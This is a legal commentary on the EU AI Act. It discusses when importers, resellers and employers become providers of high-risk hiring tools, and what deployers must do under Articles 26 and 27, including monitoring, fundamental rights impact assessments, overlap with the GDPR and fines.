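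The rule on rebranding applies "without prejudice" to contracts that allocate the obligations differently. In Schöbel's view, a contract cannot change the public-law duties. This seems a better reading than one that lets the importer leave the provider's role with the developer, since employers and authorities see the name on the tool and not the contract. The contract can still require the developer to do the testing and paperwork, or to compensate the importer for a fine, but the importer remains answerable to the authorities.

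The rule covers only tools already on the EU market. If the importer rebrands the tool before its first EU sale, the importer is probably the provider under Article 3, although that definition fits poorly if the importer did not commission the tool. No earlier EU provider would then have a duty to cooperate under Article 25(2), so the importer should secure the documentation by contract.

### A distributor retrains the tool

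A reseller that retrains the model on its retail clients' hiring records becomes the provider under Article 25 if the retraining is a substantial modification and the tool remains high-risk. A change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Feiler and Beat König co-wrote the Pehlivan commentary's chapter on the Act's definitions, including this one.

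After retraining, the tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's falls from about 0.86 to 0.7. If the original provider assessed the tool against a minimum of 0.8 and did not plan for this retraining, the reseller has made a substantial modification and must carry out a new conformity assessment for the retrained version. The original provider owes the reseller the same cooperation it would owe the importer, but remains the provider of the copies the reseller did not modify.

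A contract can forbid retraining or set a price for the developer's help. But a reseller that retrains the tool anyway still becomes its provider, and the Act does not mention contracts that divide the obligations differently in that case. The developer may not find out about the retraining. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

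If retraining improves the ratio to 0.95, the English and German definitions could lead to different results. The English definition refers to a change that "affected" compliance, which could include an improvement. The German text, which is equally authentic, uses "beeinträchtigt", meaning "impaired". The German wording gives the more sensible result here, because a company should not need a new assessment merely for making a tool fairer.

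### Harder cases of retraining and reconfiguration

Schnurr applies the rule to a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool to rank candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds analysis of candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed. If the video feature inferred emotions, the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work would probably apply, and a new assessment would not lift it.

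He then changes one thing at a time, and the answers become less certain:

- The retailer uses the unchanged tool for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones. Schnurr finds the law ambiguous where a purpose grows within a single Annex III use. Read literally, the definition covers this change, because the assessment was for entry-level jobs only.
- The retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift performance between groups. This is safest if the original assessment planned the retraining and set limits for the results.
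- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings. The vendor plainly foresaw that customers would use these controls, but it may not have tested every setting. It should test the range it offers and block the rest.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which changes accuracy significantly. The vendor remains the provider, but needs a new assessment if the change is substantial.

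Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after sale if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. Yearly retraining may not count as continued learning, but planning it still helps because the definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes. Schnurr notes that this lets providers choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A promise to "retrain as needed" should not be enough, since nobody can assess the result of an unspecified change in advance.

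Schnurr draws on the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules. It treats a changed product as new if three conditions are met: the original risk assessment did not foresee the change in performance, purpose or type; the hazard has changed or the risk has risen; and someone then supplies or uses the product. The guide also says that companies need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. A new assessment of a retrained ranking tool would therefore concentrate on data, accuracy and bias.

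Schnurr wants the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, to publish examples of changes that do and do not count, with numerical thresholds where feasible. He would generally leave routine updates outside the rule. CERRE discloses that members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft provided support or input for the series, and large technology companies have an interest in a narrow rule. But Schnurr also suggests a check on small changes that add up. If each yearly retraining lowers the ratio by 0.02, a tool that starts at 0.86 reaches 0.78 after four years. Each drop is small, so the provider should compare each new version with the one it first assessed, not with last year's.

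The high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. Article 111 exempts tools sold before then unless their design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus recitals, one lawful sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same type and model. A provider could therefore sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without certification. It is unclear whether ordinary retraining would count as a significant design change.

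### An employer sets a chatbot to rank applicants

An employer can become a provider without altering any software. If it licenses a general chatbot and tells its recruiters to upload CVs and ask for a ranking, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25(1)(c), the employer is then both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. It needs technical documentation, bias testing and a quality management system, even though another company trained the model.

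The chatbot's maker must cooperate unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the licence terms ban use in hiring, the employer could therefore have all the duties and no right to help under Article 25(2).

Article 25(4) might still help the employer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI system or model used in it to agree in writing on the information, access and assistance the provider needs. Schnurr observed that this paragraph contains no similar opt-out, so it was unclear whether a supplier that had banned high-risk uses still had to make such an agreement. The Omnibus rewrote both paragraphs after his paper but did not settle the question. An employer that wants to rank applicants with a chatbot should negotiate the supplier's help first, or buy a tool made for that purpose.

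Who changes the purpose is less clear when a recruiter acts alone. Schöbel reports the view that an employer is generally not responsible for an employee's unauthorised change of purpose if it can show that it took suitable precautions, such as giving unmistakable instructions. No court has decided the point under the AI Act. In their presentation *Die Definition des Anbieters im AI Act* (2025), Horn and Bunz, two lawyers at Taylor Wessing, see a reason for caution in case C-741/21, where the Court of Justice refused to let a company escape GDPR damages by pointing to instructions it had given its staff. They acknowledge that liability for damages differs from the role of provider, but consider the underlying question comparable. They recommend technical blocks, training and consistent enforcement alongside any ban.

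How the Act treats milder uses is also unclear. Schnurr describes recruiters who rank candidates themselves but ask a general AI assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. A plain summary may be only a preparatory task, but a comparison that scores people's suitability looks much more like profiling.

### Ordinary users and responsibility

Horn and Bunz object that companies can go from user to provider without noticing, and ask whether some avoid AI for this reason. Schnurr similarly warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. AI agents make this problem worse, because a general system that plans and uses tools by itself might start sorting applicants as part of a wider task, even though no one chose that use.

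The usual reply is that whoever controls how a system is used should be responsible for it. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, interprets Article 25 this way, and Horn and Bunz explain that the rule protects the original provider, which cannot control a later change of purpose. This is a good reason to hold the employer responsible for deciding to rank people with a chatbot, but a weaker reason to make it document training data it has never seen. Horn and Bunz conclude that companies can manage the risk and that the definition of a provider is not in itself an "innovation killer".

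The Act does not always treat the company that controls a system as its provider. Under the branding rule, the name on the product can matter more than who developed it. Hüger and Radtke (2025), in *Der Anbieter als Regelungsadressat nach der KI-Verordnung*, show how a corporate group could use this by putting a limited-liability subsidiary's name on a system, or by having the subsidiary do the significant fine-tuning. Market surveillance authorities could still reach other companies involved, but the fines for breaching a provider's duties would fall on the subsidiary. Hüger and Radtke find no convincing way to correct this by interpreting the definition of a provider, but they see some room to do so through national rules on fines or a broad concept of "undertaking" that would include the parent company.

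## An employer, a public hospital and a bank use high-risk AI

If a private logistics company and a public hospital buy the applicant-ranking tool, and a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants, all three are deployers. Heuking's *Obligations of Providers and Operators of AI Systems in the EU* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives users of bought-in applicant tools and credit-scoring systems as typical examples of deployers. All three must comply with Article 26, and the hospital and the bank must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. According to the contents list from its publisher, Globe Law and Business, the commentary covers Article 26 on pages 221 to 227 and Article 27 on pages 228 to 232.

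### The employer's duties

Article 26 requires the logistics company to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the tool according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions tell recruiters to read every application, the company can't let them stop after the top twenty. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the article's current wording from the EU's consolidated text.

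The company must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to depart from the ranking probably lacks the authority. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by a civil society organisation, warns that the softened duty on AI literacy could leave staff without the skills or confidence to challenge AI decisions. The Omnibus did not change Article 26, so the people who oversee a high-risk system must still have training. But a department head who only receives the shortlist may know little about how the tool produced it.

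Much of this depends on what the provider supplied. The company implements the oversight measures the provider indicated, monitors the tool according to the provider's instructions, and can keep only the logs the tool generates. If the instructions don't cover shortlisting rates by group, the company could follow them exactly and still miss a large gap between the rates for men and women.

Applicants write their own CVs, but the company writes the job descriptions and screening questions. It must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose. "Representative" suits a large data set better than a single job description, so relevance will probably matter more here. If the company asks for ten years of unbroken experience for a job that doesn't need it, the tool may rank applicants with career breaks lower, even though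 the provider removed that factor from the model.

#### Monitoring and suspension

Over six months, 100 men and 200 women apply for the company's part-time jobs. The tool shortlists 30 of the men (30%) and 30 of the women (15%), so a woman is half as likely as a man to be shortlisted. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

If the company has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor. Hacker and colleagues explain that these duties apply only if the risk exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose. The provider assessed the tool against a minimum ratio of 0.8, so the company would struggle to defend a ratio of 0.5 as acceptable. The company must suspend "the use of that system",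 so it would be risky to keep using the tool even for full-time jobs.

If the company identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. According to WilmerHale's *Obligations for Deployers, Providers, Importers and Distributors of High-Risk AI Systems*, serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination against applicants could therefore count. If the company cannot reach the provider, it must follow the reporting rules for providers, which WilmerHale says set a general limit of 15 days.

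#### Logs and information

Like the provider, the company must normally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the provider hosts the tool, the provider may control the logs, so the contract should give the company access to them.

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers. For a hiring tool, the affected workers are mainly employees who apply for another post in the company. External applicants have a separate right to know that they are subject to the tool, even if it only assists a recruiter. Article 26 does not specify when or how the employer must tell them, but a notice on the application form would be sensible. Heuking also mentions the right under Article 86 to have a decision explained on request, which is of little use to applicants who don't know that a tool ranked them.

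### Does tort law make monitoring redundant?

Hacker and colleagues propose removing the monitoring and suspension duties where tort law, the general law on compensation for harm, already imposes them. Under tort law, anyone who uses a potentially harmful product must take reasonable precautions, including monitoring it and stopping if the danger is serious enough. Tort law covers all AI systems, high-risk or not, and courts have decades of experience with it. Hacker and colleagues also doubt that deployers always know more than providers about how a system behaves in use, a traditional reason for making deployers monitor it. They would keep the duties to report serious incidents because these serve as a warning.

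The interviews show why companies might want this change. One AI provider said that its customers were afraid of Article 26 and needed reassurance. A large industrial company with more than 4,000 software applications expected an "insane administrative effort" because almost all its software would eventually contain AI. That fear seems exaggerated, since Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems and most business software isn't used for any purpose listed in Annex III.

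The legal argument is weaker for hiring than the study suggests. Its main example is a 2013 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Someone defamed by a search suggestion can see it and complain, but a rejected applicant can't see the ranking, let alone the shortlisting rates for 300 people, and so has little reason to sue and little evidence to use. The study acknowledges that tort law has no public enforcement apparatus. An employer that stopped monitoring would also find fewer serious incidents, which would weaken the reporting duties the study would keep.

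### Special rules for the hospital and the bank

The hospital has the same duties as the logistics company when it uses the ranking tool. If it is a public authority, it must also register its use of the tool in the EU database. If the tool itself is missing from the database, such a hospital must not use it and must tell the provider or distributor. Whether a public hospital counts as a "public authority" may depend on how national law organises it. Article 27 avoids this difficulty by referring to "bodies governed by public law", which describes a public hospital better.

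If EU financial services law regulates the bank's internal governance, the bank fulfils the monitoring duty in Article 26 by complying with those governance rules. It keeps the logs as part of its financial services documentation. Read literally, the exception covers only monitoring, so the bank must still report serious incidents and suspend a credit-scoring system that presents a risk.

### Who must assess fundamental rights

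Article 27 requires two groups of deployers to carry out an assessment. The first is bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services, when they use systems listed in Annex III other than those for critical infrastructure. The hospital is a body governed by public law, and Annex III lists hiring, so the hospital must assess its ranking tool. The second is deployers, public or private, that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The bank is in this group because it uses a credit-scoring system.

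The logistics company is in neither group, so it does not have to assess its ranking tool under Article 27. If the bank bought the same tool for its own recruitment, it would not have to assess it either, unless the bank provided public services. The bank would also not have to assess AI that detects financial fraud, because Annex III excludes such systems from the credit-scoring category.

It is less clear whether a private clinic that treats patients for the public health service must assess a tool it uses to recruit nurses. The clinic probably provides a public service, but recruiting nurses is not itself that service. Article 27 bases the duty on the type of organisation, which suggests that the duty applies to the clinic.

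#### Why banks but not employers?

An applicant to the hospital therefore gets a protection that an applicant to the logistics company lacks, although both organisations use the same tool. Hacker and colleagues think the difference between private deployers is hard to justify under the principle of equality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to the recitals, credit and insurance affect people's ability to take part in society and can lead to discrimination. Hacker and colleagues reply that hiring carries a similar risk, and conclude that Article 27 should cover either all private deployers of high-risk AI or none.

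This is a good objection, but it supports extending the duty to employers at least as much as it supports exempting banks, and the Omnibus made neither change.

The study also objects that Article 27 requires banks to consider all fundamental rights, although the Charter directly binds private parties only in exceptional cases, mainly for equality and certain social rights. It proposes that deployers instead assess risks to "interests protected by fundamental rights", in line with the provider's duty under Article 9. Private deployers could then weigh their own rights against those interests. But a bank can assess its effect on a right without being directly bound by that right. Article 9 also refers to risks to fundamental rights, and the study acknowledges in a footnote that this raises the same doctrinal problem.

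### The hospital's assessment

Article 27 lists six items. For the ranking tool, the hospital's assessment could look like this:

- The hospital describes its process. The personnel office uploads applications for nursing posts, the tool ranks them, and ward managers choose whom to interview.
- It plans to use the tool for two years from January 2028, for about 150 vacancies a year.
- The people likely to be affected are all applicants, particularly women returning from career breaks, older nurses, applicants with disabilities and nurses who trained abroad.
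- To identify the specific risks of harm, the hospital uses the provider's instructions. They report that the tool shortlists 28% of men and 24% of women, but contain no results for nurses who trained abroad.
- For human oversight, two trained recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications every month and can change the ranking, as the instructions recommend.
- If harm occurs, the hospital stops using the tool and rereads the rejected applications. A named director is responsible, and applicants can complain to a contact point.

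The missing results matter because a hospital may recruit many nurses from abroad. The hospital asks the provider for a further test, in which the tool shortlists 30% of locally trained nurses and 12% of those trained abroad. Article 27 does not specify what the hospital should do next, set an acceptable level of risk or expressly prohibit the hospital from going ahead. The GDPR is stricter, since an organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing if a high risk remains. The hospital would still be unwise to proceed, because it could breach equality law and might have to suspend the tool almost immediately under Article 26.

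Article 27 also prescribes no method for rating risks. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note that is not official EU guidance, proposes one for EU-funded researchers. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity for each right on four levels, without using numerical scores or averaging across rights. This would suit the hospital and the bank, because neither could offset a high risk of discrimination with a low risk to privacy.

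#### Updates, notification and the template

The hospital must complete the assessment before it first uses the tool. In similar cases, it may rely on its own earlier assessment or on one by the provider, although the provider's is unlikely to describe how this hospital's ward managers use the list. If the hospital later starts ranking doctors as well as nurses, or changes its oversight, it must update the information.

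The hospital must notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment and submit a completed template. The authority does not have to approve the assessment before the hospital starts. Article 27 is unclear about whether the hospital must notify the authority again after an update. A deployer may be exempt from notification if the authority has allowed the system onto the market without the usual conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons under Article 46.

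The template is still a draft. The European Commission announced it on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* and invited comments until 15 January 2027. The draft follows the six items in Article 27 and comes with an explanatory notice on which deployers must do an assessment and when. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test it on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans to offer an automated version online.

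Hacker and colleagues warned in 2025 that a questionnaire with automated tools could become a box-ticking exercise, or a "paper tiger" that costs deployers money and protects few people. They also noted that Article 27 does little to involve the people affected. A well-designed form could reduce the risk of box-ticking by asking for evidence, such as shortlisting rates, instead of yes-or-no answers, but the hospital could still complete it without talking to any nurses who trained abroad.

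### Overlap with data protection

The logistics company is exempt from the Article 27 assessment but will probably still need a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and automated scoring that largely decides who gets an interview will usually meet that test. When a deployer must carry out a data protection impact assessment, Article 26 requires it to use the provider's instructions. The hospital and the bank will usually need both assessments.

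The two assessments partly overlap, since both describe how the organisation uses the system, whom this affects and what could go wrong. The "rights and freedoms" in the GDPR go beyond privacy, so a good data protection assessment should already consider discrimination. Requiring a bank to write all this twice would add cost without protecting borrowers any further.

The Omnibus addressed this by rewriting Article 27(4) and (5), as the European Parliament and Council's text shows. Originally, if the data protection assessment already met one of the duties, the fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" it. Deployers may now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment, and the template must allow for this.

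ECNL welcomes the decision to keep a separate assessment. It argues that organisations do not publish data protection assessments and that these rarely cover fundamental rights fully. ECNL had recommended cross-references in its guide. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, is warier. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), it says it wants to monitor whether cross-references become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection risks.

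The amended wording gives some protection against this, because a cross-reference helps only if the data protection assessment already meets the duty in question. If the hospital's data protection assessment covers only security, retention and access to CVs, it cannot use that assessment to answer the question about harm to nurses who trained abroad. Data protection law also focuses on people whose data an organisation processes, so it may not cover someone with a disability who gives up on an inaccessible application form before submitting any data.

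A combined document is feasible. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan data protection network, has users describe the project once and then decide separately whether each assessment is necessary. It is 64 pages long, so combining the two does not necessarily make the work short. The argument about duplication is strongest for the description of the system and weakest for the groups at risk, human oversight and complaints, where the hospital will probably have to write something new.

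### Fines for deployers

Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but only for breaches of the provisions it lists. In the 2024 version, the list includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but omits Article 27, which requires the fundamental rights assessment. The logistics company could therefore be fined for failing to monitor the tool, but the bank could not be fined under this paragraph for skipping the assessment.

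Heuking's summary describes this level of fines more broadly, as applying to "violations of other obligations", including those for high-risk AI. Reading the list literally seems safer, because a fine needs a clear legal basis. Bosman, a commentator cited by Hacker and colleagues, took the same approach to the original provider's duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) and concluded that a breach carried no fine. The Omnibus has since made that breach punishable. ECNL's review of the May 2026 deal mentions no similar change for Article 27, though ECNL would have had reason to welcome one, so the gap has probably survived. A bank should still check the current list before relying on that gap.

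Skipping the assessment would carry other risks for the bank. Article 99(1) requires Member States to set penalties and other enforcement measures for breaches of the Act, which may allow national sanctions. A missing assessment could also count against the bank if a rejected borrower sued for discrimination. Whether the hospital can be fined depends even more on national law, because each Member State decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. In some countries, the hospital may therefore avoid a fine even for breaching Article 26.
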